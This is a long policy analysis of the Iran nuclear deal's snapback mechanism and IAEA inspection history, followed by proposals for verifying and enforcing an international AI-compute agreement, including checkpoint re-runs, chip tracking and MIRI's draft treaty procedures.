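Iran's record supports both of them to some extent. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran for months and refurbished the rooms, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. In 2020 Iran refused access to two old sites for about seven months. The IAEA got in using its ordinary safeguards powers and a Board resolution, and again found uranium particles. But at the Parchin military base, where the IAEA suspected tests of explosives for a weapon, Iran delayed a visit from 2012 to 2015 and rebuilt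 much of the site. The IAEA concluded that this had seriously undermined its ability to determine what had happened there.

So 24 days was probably short enough to catch work with nuclear material, but much too long to catch some other activities the deal banned, such as simulating a nuclear explosion on a computer. Someone can delete or move the files in an afternoon, and a simulation leaves no traces of nuclear material for an inspector to swab. Most evidence of a forbidden AI training run would also be computer files.

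### Two attempts in 2020

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its commitments. A year later, Iran announced that it would stop keeping some of them.

On 14 January 2020 France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, took Iran's breaches to the Joint Commission. The participants extended the 15-day deadline on 23 January and again, indefinitely, on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

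The E3 had reasons to delay snapback. It would restore six resolutions at once, and Iran warned that it might then leave the NPT. The Europeans also wanted to keep the deal alive in case the United States rejoined it. The deal gave them a milder option, which was to stop performing some of their own commitments. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), when some of the deal's restrictions on Iran expired in October 2023, European countries kept their national sanctions, citing Iran's non-compliance. This had no visible effect on Iran's enrichment.

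Meanwhile Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium grew. The notification the E3 eventually sent, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2025), gives the IAEA's figures. Iran had 372 kg in November 2019, none of it enriched above 4.5 per cent, and 8,413 kg by May 2025, including 409 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and most of the enrichment work needed to reach that level is already done at 60 per cent. By the IAEA's measure, 409 kg is more than nine times the amount from which a bomb becomes possible.

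The United States tried to trigger snapback on 20 August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that resolution 2231 listed the United States by name as a participant, and that leaving the deal could not change the text of a Council resolution. Thirteen of the Council's other fourteen members disagreed, and its president took no action on the notification. In September, the United States announced that UN sanctions were back in force, but almost no other government applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

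The American reading had some basis, since the resolution lists the participants and does not specify what happens if one leaves. But even an automatic penalty depends on other governments accepting that someone entitled to trigger it has done so, and the resolution gave no one the authority to decide that. The same gap caused trouble again five years later.

### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

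On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its ordinary safeguards agreement under the NPT. The finding especially concerned Iran's failure over several years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. It had a different legal basis from snapback, and the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council at that point.

Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) recounts that the IAEA was due to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning and the visit never took place. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Its parliament passed a law requiring the Supreme National Security Council to consider every inspection request, according to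 a Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted by the Iranian news agency ABNA in *Grossi*.

The finding is very unlikely to have caused the war, even though the attack followed it. Israel cannot have planned an operation of that size overnight, and Netanyahu said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024. The vote may, however, have made the attack easier to justify abroad.

### Thirty days in 2025

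Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and snapback would expire with it. On 8 August the E3 (2025) warned that they would trigger snapback unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution by the end of the month or accepted their offer of an extension. The extension would have required Iran to let inspectors back in, account for its highly enriched uranium and resume talks with the United States. Iran did not accept, and on 28 August the E3 notified the Security Council.

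The mechanism then ran on schedule. On 19 September, the Council voted on the resolution to continue the relief. It failed with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A resolution needs nine votes in favour to pass, so no one had to veto it. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months and lost by the same numbers. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

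The sanctions returned because the Security Council voted on whether to continue the relief rather than on whether to impose sanctions. If the nine states that voted against continuing the relief had instead proposed new sanctions under the ordinary rules, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution.

Iran, Russia and China said the notification was void. Iran argued that the E3 had forfeited their rights as participants by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits after the American withdrawal. Russia added that the E3 had not first exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. The E3 replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and spent the five years since in talks.

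If the 2020 complaint had no longer counted, the E3 would have had to start again on 28 August 2025. They could not have notified the Council until 2 October, and the 30 days would have ended on 1 November, two weeks after the resolution expired. A participant that agreed in good faith to an indefinite extension could therefore have lost its remedy.

The E3 had the better case on the text. Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance, and the E3, unlike the United States, had never left the deal. The deal also calls for a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure, which the E3's letter did at some length. But no court or panel could rule on the matter. After the vote of 26 September, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", as the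 United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records.

### Sanctions without a committee

Council members therefore disagree about whether the sanctions are legally in force. Britain, France and the United States hold that all UN members must apply the restored sanctions, which ban Iranian enrichment and restrict arms sales, finance and shipping. Russia and China maintain that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025.

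Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct the bodies that monitor them. Under the old resolutions, a Council committee oversees the sanctions with help from a panel of experts. By September 2026 the committee could not work because the Council had not agreed on a chair. Diplomats said that Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the panel. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate, which had 11 votes in favour, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain insisted that the veto left the sanctions in force. That follows from its reading of the law, but the Council no longer has independent reports on who is breaking them.

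Russia and China have less power over the Council's agenda, because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. The IAEA Board referred its 2025 finding to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, and the Council met on the Iran sanctions the next day (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). Russia and China opposed the meeting and lost by 11 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (Tehran Times, *End of the ‘unipolar order’*). The meeting did not revive the sanctions committee.

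It is hard to know how much the restored UN sanctions have cost Iran, because the United States had kept it out of much of the world's banking system since 2018 and the European Union restored its own sanctions straight after snapback. China, Iran's main oil customer, does not recognise the UN sanctions. Iran had still not accounted for its uranium by November 2026, despite whatever pressure they added.

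### What closed the sites to inspectors

Critics of snapback say that it drove the inspectors out. Most of the loss of access came earlier or had another cause.

In response to American sanctions, Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021, more than four years before snapback. The E3 pointed out in their notification that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production even before the strikes of June 2025. The strikes then closed the bombed sites, more than two months before the E3 wrote to the Council.

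The threat of snapback may even have improved Iran's cooperation with inspectors for a while. On 9 September 2025, twelve days into the 30-day period, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections at all sites, including the bombed ones. France said this was not enough, because Iran had taken no concrete step and still would not say where its highly enriched uranium was. By November, with UN sanctions back, inspectors had visited several undamaged sites, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. Later that month the IAEA's Board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. Snapback and the Board's pressure probably did reduce Iran's cooperation then, though Iran had not yet opened a bombed site under the agreement and may never have intended to.

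The second war did more damage. American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors got into the Bushehr power station that September but nowhere else. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran would not open the damaged sites until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected the IAEA wanted access to measure how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). A state that fears another attack has a reason to hide what survived the last one, whether or not it faces sanctions.

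The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. The agency does not know where that uranium is now, but this does not prove that Iran has diverted any of it. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his staff had seen no work to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

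Snapback worked as a way of reaching a decision. Sanctions returned 30 days after notification, and no veto stopped them. But more than five and a half years passed between the E3's first complaint and the return of sanctions, while Iran built up nearly all of its highly enriched uranium. Using snapback earlier might have prevented this buildup, or it might have driven Iran out of the NPT in 2020. The E3 could not know which. Because they had only one very large penalty to use, they kept putting off the choice until snapback was about to expire. Several smaller penalties, each with its own date, would have been easier to use early.

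An AI agreement could use the reversed vote if it began by lifting restrictions, such as chip export controls, that would return unless the parties voted to keep them lifted. Chip-making states could restore those controls through their own customs services, without waiting for a committee to agree on a chair. The method would be much less useful against a party that already made its own chips.

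## Evidence about AI development, who holds it and how fast it can be checked

Before the parties to an AI agreement vote on restoring chip controls, they need to know what the accused state's chips have been used for. The accused side usually holds the files that would show this, so researchers have been looking since 2023 for ways a developer could prove what it did with its chips without handing its model to a rival.

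*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the basic design. Each AI chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. A saved copy is of little use to inspectors without the record of the training run, and neither will exist for chips they don't know about.

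Later researchers kept most of this design and looked harder at how a determined government might defeat it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on the published literature and 18 expert interviews for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for RAND, an American research institute. The paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, covers six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that states could get around the technical methods until research advances considerably. Methods that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its accomplices carefully.

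### Records inside the data centre

Chips could supply the most direct evidence. A chip with suitable security features could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced the result. Inspectors would have to trust the chip, and Baker and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own security technologies and AMD's comparable ones. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware fault after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

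Network taps are separate devices that record the data passing between chips or servers. Engineers could add some versions to existing equipment. But a complete record would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds at each tap, so the taps would have to keep random samples or process the data as it passed. Investigators who started a month later could not recover the data the taps had discarded.

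Hashes offer a partial workaround for this. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, in practice any change to the file produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. A developer can therefore give an inspectorate the hash today and keep the file secret. If inspectors need the file later, they can recalculate the hash to check that the file has not changed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies this to network traffic. Inspectors would capture, hash and timestamp everything that entered or left a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the hashed traffic.

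A hash can show that a file has not changed since the hash was deposited, but it cannot recover a deleted file or show that a declaration in the file was true. An agreement would need to treat an operator's failure to produce the file behind a deposited hash as a violation, perhaps with an exception for documented equipment failures. Otherwise, an operator with something to hide would be better off deleting the file than producing it.

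Records of how people use a finished model may be the shortest-lived. Checking that a company runs the model it declared requires some of its users' prompts and the model's answers, which can include medical records or state secrets. To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest a short storage period, "perhaps days", especially when inspectors find no discrepancies. Storage would be cheap, as they estimate it would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing the data. They also suggest that large customers could keep their own records, or that inspectors could use hashes to pick a random sample for the company to keep, without seeing its contents.

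### Re-running part of a declared computation

Suppose State B declares a training run below the cap. Inspectors could repeat the whole run to test the declaration, but that would take as much computing as the original. Researchers propose repeating small parts of it instead:

1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed, a number that can fix the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, devised a way for inspectors to verify that commitment.
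2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points, and deposits their hashes.
3. The developer declares the code, the data and the amount of computing, and gives inspectors protected access to the checkpoints.
4. Inspectors check the hashes and choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
5. On chips that both sides trust, inspectors load the earlier checkpoint of each pair and run the declared code on the declared data.
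6. They compare the result with the later checkpoint. Small differences can come from the hardware, but a large one means that the declaration is probably false.

Inspectors can detect extensive falsification from a small sample because the developer cannot predict which parts they will choose. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments between checkpoints, of which 100 are false. If inspectors re-run 10 segments, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that is false. If they re-run 30, the chance rises to about 96 per cent. But if only one segment were false, a sample of 10 would find it only 1 per cent of the time, so Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that need little computation and can be applied to every segment.

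A matching result also has to be hard to fake. A model temporarily fits its most recent training data unusually well, and Choi and colleagues used this to test whether a checkpoint had just seen the data that the developer declared. In experiments, their checks caught a wide variety of false declarations, including every kind known from earlier research. Baker and colleagues warn that few such tests exist and that new kinds of deception might pass them. Developers also can't fix the order of the data in advance when the model generates new data during training, so inspectors would need other checks for that kind of training.

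The time a re-run takes depends mostly on how many trusted chips the inspectors have. If B's run took ten weeks and inspectors repeat 1 per cent of it with a hundredth as many chips as B used, they will need another ten weeks. With ten times as many trusted chips, they would need one week. They could also test segments during the run. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines continuous on-site verification with the re-running of declared work. But trusted chips do not yet exist in any significant quantity, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) calls a data centre secure enough for both sides "a tall order".

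Even a perfect match proves only that the declared run took place. To look for other work on the same chips, inspectors would need compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours available at a site with the chip-hours its declared work required. The comparison is imprecise because a chip may use from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its capacity, depending on the task and how well engineers have programmed it. An honest but inefficient developer might therefore be unable to account for all its hours. At a site with 100,000 chips, an uncertainty of 10 per cent leaves the equivalent of 10,000 chips unexplained.

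None of this works for the undeclared building in State B, which someone has to find first. Inspectors have no declared code, checkpoints or deposited hashes for it, so they have nothing to re-run.

### Evidence from outside the building

Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They cite an image classifier that found every data centre above this size in its sample and missed every one below it. A data centre a tenth as large can use cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. The limit comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones, but it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could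 not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A site near that limit, with 10,000 H100s, could reach A and B's cap of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days if each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. To detect the site before then, a satellite would have to photograph it and an analyst would have to recognise it.

Electricity records can narrow the search. A data centre draws a large, steady load, though smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a data centre's energy use to estimate roughly how much computing it does, but the estimate may reveal only large violations. The local utility holds the records, and a government suspected of non-compliance could tell it to withhold them. Inside a declared site, sensors could take much finer readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply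 Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip.

Supply records are harder for the accused state to suppress, because much of the supply chain is abroad. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced lithography machines. Customs offices and banks may also have records of a sale. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings that housed only 15 per cent of the total. Supply records could show State A that State B had bought far more chips than it declared, but not where B had put them.

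Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. Tracking would work best for chips made after an agreement took effect. Inspectors would have to find older chips through declarations, sales records and searches, and a state with its own chip factories would hold the production records itself.

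### What employees know

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Builders, electricians and suppliers might also notice a data centre that is missing from the official list. If a company orders its network logs deleted, its employees can still remember what happened, but the company can pressure them.

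Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office run by the inspectorate. If everyone goes and each visit lasts equally long, the employer cannot tell who reported something. An employee who knows of no violation could still help by reading the part of the company's declaration that covers their own work, on a supervised computer, and telling the inspectors whether it is accurate.

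Evidence from employees could become weaker as AI systems take over more engineering, since fewer people would then know what a company was training. A government might also restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group. Some employees could make false claims for money. Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only for claims that inspectors could confirm independently.

### How long the evidence lasts

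The table lists these kinds of evidence. "No time found" means that a figure is missing, not that a record disappears quickly or a check is slow.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Who could withhold or delete it | How long a check takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip logs | Data centre operator | No time found | The operator | No time found |
| Network traffic | Operator, or inspectors with taps | A full record fills 1 TB in 0.1–10 seconds per tap; samples can last longer | The operator, which may also hold the decryption keys | No time found |
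| Checkpoints, code and training data | Developer | As long as the developer keeps them; no minimum found | The developer | Depends on the share re-run and the number of trusted chips |
| Deposited hashes | Inspectorate | As long as the inspectorate keeps them | The developer can withhold the files behind them | No time found |
| Users' prompts and answers | AI company or its customers | "Perhaps days", as Baker and colleagues suggest | The company or its customers | No time found |
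| Power use | Utility, operator, or inspectors with sensors | No time found | The utility or operator, possibly on government orders | No time found |
| Satellite images | The government or company that took them | As long as the owner archives them | The owner, for example to protect its methods | No time found |
| Supply records | Chip makers, customs offices and banks | No time found | The firms, or the states where they operate | No time found |
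| Staff testimony | Employees | Probably years, though memories fade | Employers or governments, by intimidation | No time found |

The lack of figures in the last column is a serious problem for anyone drafting deadlines. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could set an inspection at 84 hours because people knew roughly how long it takes to search a factory and test samples. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, which could time each check as well as test whether it works.

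### The cost of speed, and false alarms

How soon inspectors notice a violation depends partly on how often they look. Baker and colleagues give a rough rule that, for most methods, checking X times faster costs about X times more. By that rule, weekly checks would cost about 13 times as much as quarterly ones, but they would shorten the longest wait for the next check from 13 weeks to one. State B's forbidden run had ten weeks left, so the rest of it could fit between two quarterly checks. But if governments need days to answer questions and decide what to do, finishing a check a few hours sooner will rarely change the outcome.

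More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose an inspectorate checks 200 sites every week, and each check of an innocent site has a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm. Its 10,400 checks a year would produce about 104 false alarms, or two a week. Quarterly checks with the same error rate would produce only eight a year. These numbers are illustrative, since no AI inspectorate exists, but 1 per cent is not a pessimistic guess. The IAEA's usual ceiling for false alarms is 5 per cent, which would mean 520 a year with weekly checks.

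If the agreement treated each alarm as an accusation, governments would receive an average of two formal charges a week about sites that had done nothing wrong. With ten days for each reply, about three such cases would be open at any time. If each charge led to an inspection, the cap of 20 inspections a year found among the drafts for an AI agreement would be reached in about ten weeks. If one site did break the rules that year, its alarm would be one of 105, and officials might well have stopped taking alarms seriously by then. Wrongly accused governments could also reasonably complain of harassment, and a guilty one could make the same complaint.

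The inspectorate can reduce false alarms by checking each alarm against a different kind of evidence before telling anyone outside. If the second test is independent and also has a 1 per cent error rate, it will leave about one false alarm a year out of the original 104. This is better than demanding stronger signs before raising an alarm, which would miss more violations. A second test also misses some violations. If each test catches 90 per cent of them, requiring both to be positive catches 81 per cent. The tests are independent only if they fail for different reasons. A faulty power meter, for example, will distort the result of every test that uses its readings.

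### Focused investigation

Some results will still be ambiguous after a second test. In those cases, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors ask for clarification and, if doubts remain, begin a focused investigation, using the ordinary methods more intensively on the site, company or people in question. Inspectors might re-run 30 segments instead of 10, interview more staff, examine more chips or buy more satellite images. An inspectorate could do this at two sites a week, but not everywhere.

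When its records for a facility do not add up, the IAEA re-establishes the facility's physical inventory. This is slow and expensive, but the expense gives operators a reason to keep their records in order. A focused investigation of this kind also lets an inspectorate pursue a doubt without accusing anyone of cheating. A similar option might have made states less reluctant to request inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

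For cases where the investigation is inconclusive, Baker and colleagues list stronger measures, including more intrusive checks, precautionary pauses and partial penalties. They set no deadlines for these measures. An agreement would need to set them, because otherwise a state could remain under focused investigation until its training run was over.

A focused investigation mainly suits declared sites, where inspectors already have records and meters to examine more closely. Inspectors have no routine checks to intensify at an undeclared building, so a credible sign that one exists should lead straight to a request for access, with its own short deadline.

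### Preserving records before arguing about them

Escalation under the older treaties generally begins with a question to the suspected state. This is risky for AI because the question warns the suspect, and a company could erase a set of checkpoints before the state answers. An agreement should require developers to keep specified records and deposit their hashes from the day a run begins. A first alarm should then automatically stop all routine deletion at the site, before anyone sends a clarification request.

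The inspectorate could order such a freeze without a vote. Keeping files for a few more months costs little, does not interrupt the developer's work and involves no accusation. False alarms would also matter much less if their immediate result was that a company had to keep some old files.

The ordinary retention period must cover the longest time the procedure could take. Suppose that inspectors check each site every 13 weeks, a state then has 10 days to answer questions, an investigation may take 60 days, and a council has 30 days to decide. A file created just after one check could be about 190 days old when the council votes. A six-month retention rule would let the developer delete it about a week before the vote. With weekly checks, the same file would be about 107 days old at the vote. An automatic freeze on deletion protects only files that still exist when an alarm triggers it. If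 developers keep users' prompts for only a few days, even weekly checks would come too late for many of them, so inspectors would have to choose their sample before the prompts were deleted.

Companies will resist giving up records that contain their most valuable secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host that covers its equipment during an inspection is expected to offer other proof of compliance. At a data centre, re-running a computation could serve as that proof. The developer would bring its files to a sealed facility. Inspectors would supply and guard the computers, and the developer would control everything that left the building. In the strictest version, only a yes-or-no answer would leave. The UK's AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic using related technology, which keeps data encrypted and lets only an agreed program access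 it.

A yes-or-no answer may not be enough in a disputed case, since the developer will want to know what it did wrong and other governments will want reasons. Baker and colleagues would let the tests reveal more as an investigation escalates. A few kilobytes might explain a discrepancy but could also disclose an algorithm, and much larger outputs could contain the model itself. More people could also examine the declarations, starting with relevant employees of the company, who may already have seen the material. As a last resort, inspectors would read the code directly. The agreement should specify in advance what inspectors may see at each stage and who must approve it. Otherwise the parties would have to negotiate access during a dispute, while the training run continued.

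A government or cloud provider can often detect a violation on its own territory or computers before an international inspectorate can. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring both to report what they find, so that failing to report would count as a sign of complicity. This would give State B a reason to investigate its own companies early, but B could fairly be blamed for not reporting only if its officials had the legal power to investigate them.

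## Draft procedures for an AI agreement, 2025–2026

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft in treaty language with a complete procedure from the first complaint to a military strike. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined in the draft as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI thinks the halt might have to last for decades. It describes the draft's numbers as best guesses and accepts that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

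### The limits and the two governments in charge

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the example of States A and B. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Other proposals would start regulating at thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). MIRI's draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to many small companies and university laboratories.

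An Executive Council governs the agreement. The United States and China are its only members at first, and it acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips and monitors their use. The Council appoints the Technical Body's head, the Director-General, for four years and can recall them. Each Council member can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. MIRI wanted a small Council because fewer members can change the rules faster, and because no agreement would work without these two countries. MIRI expects other powerful states to join the Council later.

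If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits or the permitted cluster size, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This is the Director-General's only emergency power, and it does not cover sending inspectors to a suspicious building.

### From a complaint to an inspection

Under Article XI of MIRI's draft agreement, a state that suspects another of non-compliance would send its concern to that state, the Director-General and the Council at the same time. The suspected state would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. MIRI borrowed this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention but halved its 10-day deadline because digital developments spread so quickly. MIRI adds that even 5 days may be too long.

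MIRI's own figures support that doubt. Running at full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit in 1.2 days, and 100,000 in under three hours. At the slower rate assumed earlier, 10,000 would need about three days. B could therefore break the limit before its answer was due.

MIRI deliberately set the limit low, so crossing it would not in itself be a disaster. Developers had already trained several well-known models with more computing, including DeepSeek-R1 at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The other parties would therefore probably have some time to respond after a violation began. But better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. MIRI proposes to ban research into such algorithms, partly to keep the FLOP limits meaningful. If the research continued in secret, a training run with a seemingly harmless FLOP count could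 produce a much stronger model than expected.

If B's answer does not satisfy A, A can ask the Council for a challenge inspection under Article X. If A has credible information, it can ask without waiting for the answer. B must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the owner of an undeclared site up to five days.

During those 24 hours, officials from another party may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave it. This improves on the chemical rules, under which someone can walk out with a drive in their pocket. But Article X does not require B to disconnect the site from outside networks, so B could still send out a copy of the model over them.

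Article X also gives B some protection. Both B and the party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, and the Technical Body keeps agreed lists to avoid arguments over names during a crisis. Parties can inspect sites in B's territory at most 20 times a year, unless the Council agrees to change the number. The limit guards against harassment, but it doesn't account for how many data centres a country has.

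Whistleblowers get more protection than in the older treaties. Governments must offer them and their families asylum, and any contract that forbids them to report a violation is void. Retaliation against a whistleblower is itself a violation that the Council can act on. This could be useful because a dismissal or an arrest is much easier to prove than the contents of a training run.

### State B's building under the draft

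Suppose that A reports the undeclared building with ten weeks of B's training run left. The draft would produce this timetable:

| Step | Deadline in the draft | Earliest day |
|---|---|---|
| A reports its concern | None | 0 |
| B acknowledges the report | 36 hours | 2 |
| B explains the building | 5 days | 5 |
| The Council votes on an inspection | None | 5 |
| B lets the inspectors in | 24 hours after the Council's call | 6 |
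| The inspectors finish | None | Unknown |
| The Council decides whether B broke the agreement | None | Unknown |
| The Council orders a remedy | None | Unknown |

If the Council agreed immediately, inspectors would enter on day 6, with about nine weeks of the run left. They might settle the case within an hour, because a large data centre is easy to recognise from inside and an undeclared cluster of this size is a violation whatever it is computing. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at ASI, so A would not have to prove what B intended.

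The last column depends entirely on the Council, which has no deadline for any of its decisions. It could study A's evidence for nine weeks without breaking a rule. The inspectors have no time limit either once they are inside. That helps them if B is obstructive, but it also lets B argue that nobody should judge it until the inspection is finished. The draft takes its short deadlines for the accused from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but leaves out the Convention's deadlines for the Council and the inspectors.

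The voting rule is a bigger problem, because Article X requires consensus for an inspection. If A is the United States and B is China, or the reverse, B can block the inspection of its own building. The Council would presumably also need consensus to find B in violation. If B is a third country, it has no vote, but either Council member can still protect it. The procedure would therefore work best against countries that have little AI and no powerful allies.

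A different version of the draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In this version, *Article X* requires only a majority of the Council for an inspection, and officials of a central agency, the ISIA, carry it out. A majority can also raise the limit of 20 inspections. The 24-hour deadline is the same, and B must still approve the inspectors. In a Council of two, a majority means both members, so B would lose its veto only if the Council had at least three members and the others were willing to outvote B.

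MIRI has a serious argument for consensus. Neither the United States nor China is likely to sign an agreement that lets other states order inspectors into its most valuable data centres, and the United States and Russia never accepted such an arrangement for their missiles. MIRI's draft compensates by having both governments run their own verification and requiring the Technical Body to give them everything it learns, unfiltered. If one government blocked a visit, the other would still have the chip registers, monitoring data and earlier inspection results, and the refusal would make it more suspicious.

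But the draft does not make blocking an inspection a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. With such a clause, B could still keep inspectors out, but it would be violating the agreement by doing so.

### Remedies and Protective Actions

If the Council finds a violation, its main remedies under Article XI are to impose extra monitoring or restrictions, make B give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. The milder remedies could be useful early in a dispute, when governments might hesitate to use a penalty as large as snapback. The list does not include suspending A's own duties, so if B cheated and the Council did nothing, A would have to fall back on the Vienna Convention, with its notice periods and disputes about material breach.

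A party could also take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. Under Article XII, any party with "credible evidence" that someone is developing ASI, or is about to, may do what is necessary and proportionate to stop it. The party may sabotage computers through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The target can be another party to the agreement or a state that never joined.

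The draft calls these actions a last resort. A state should normally try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. But it may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which surely include the case that the drafters most need to worry about, a training run that will end in a few weeks.

Other safeguards apply once an action begins:

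- The acting state must publish its purpose and its targets, and say when it will stop.
- It must end the action once the Technical Body or the parties confirm that the threat is over.
- It may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing a government.
- The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action met the conditions.

The Council reviews every action afterwards and can penalise a state that acted without good reason. But it would need American consent to condemn a strike by the United States. The review would mainly restrain countries outside the Council, which are the least able to strike a large data centre.

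MIRI answers that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its own security requires. It chose deadlines of hours and days, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before acting. It also argues that an open threat deters better than a vague one, and that only written rules on the use of force can restrain a state. These are good reasons to include an article on force, but they don't explain why a state should be free to use force while the Council is still considering the evidence. The draft could have required a state to request an inspection first and wait a fixed number of days, unless the accused refused entry.

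The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run falls far short of that. The parties can promise one another not to complain about a strike, but that promise does not bind a state that never joined.

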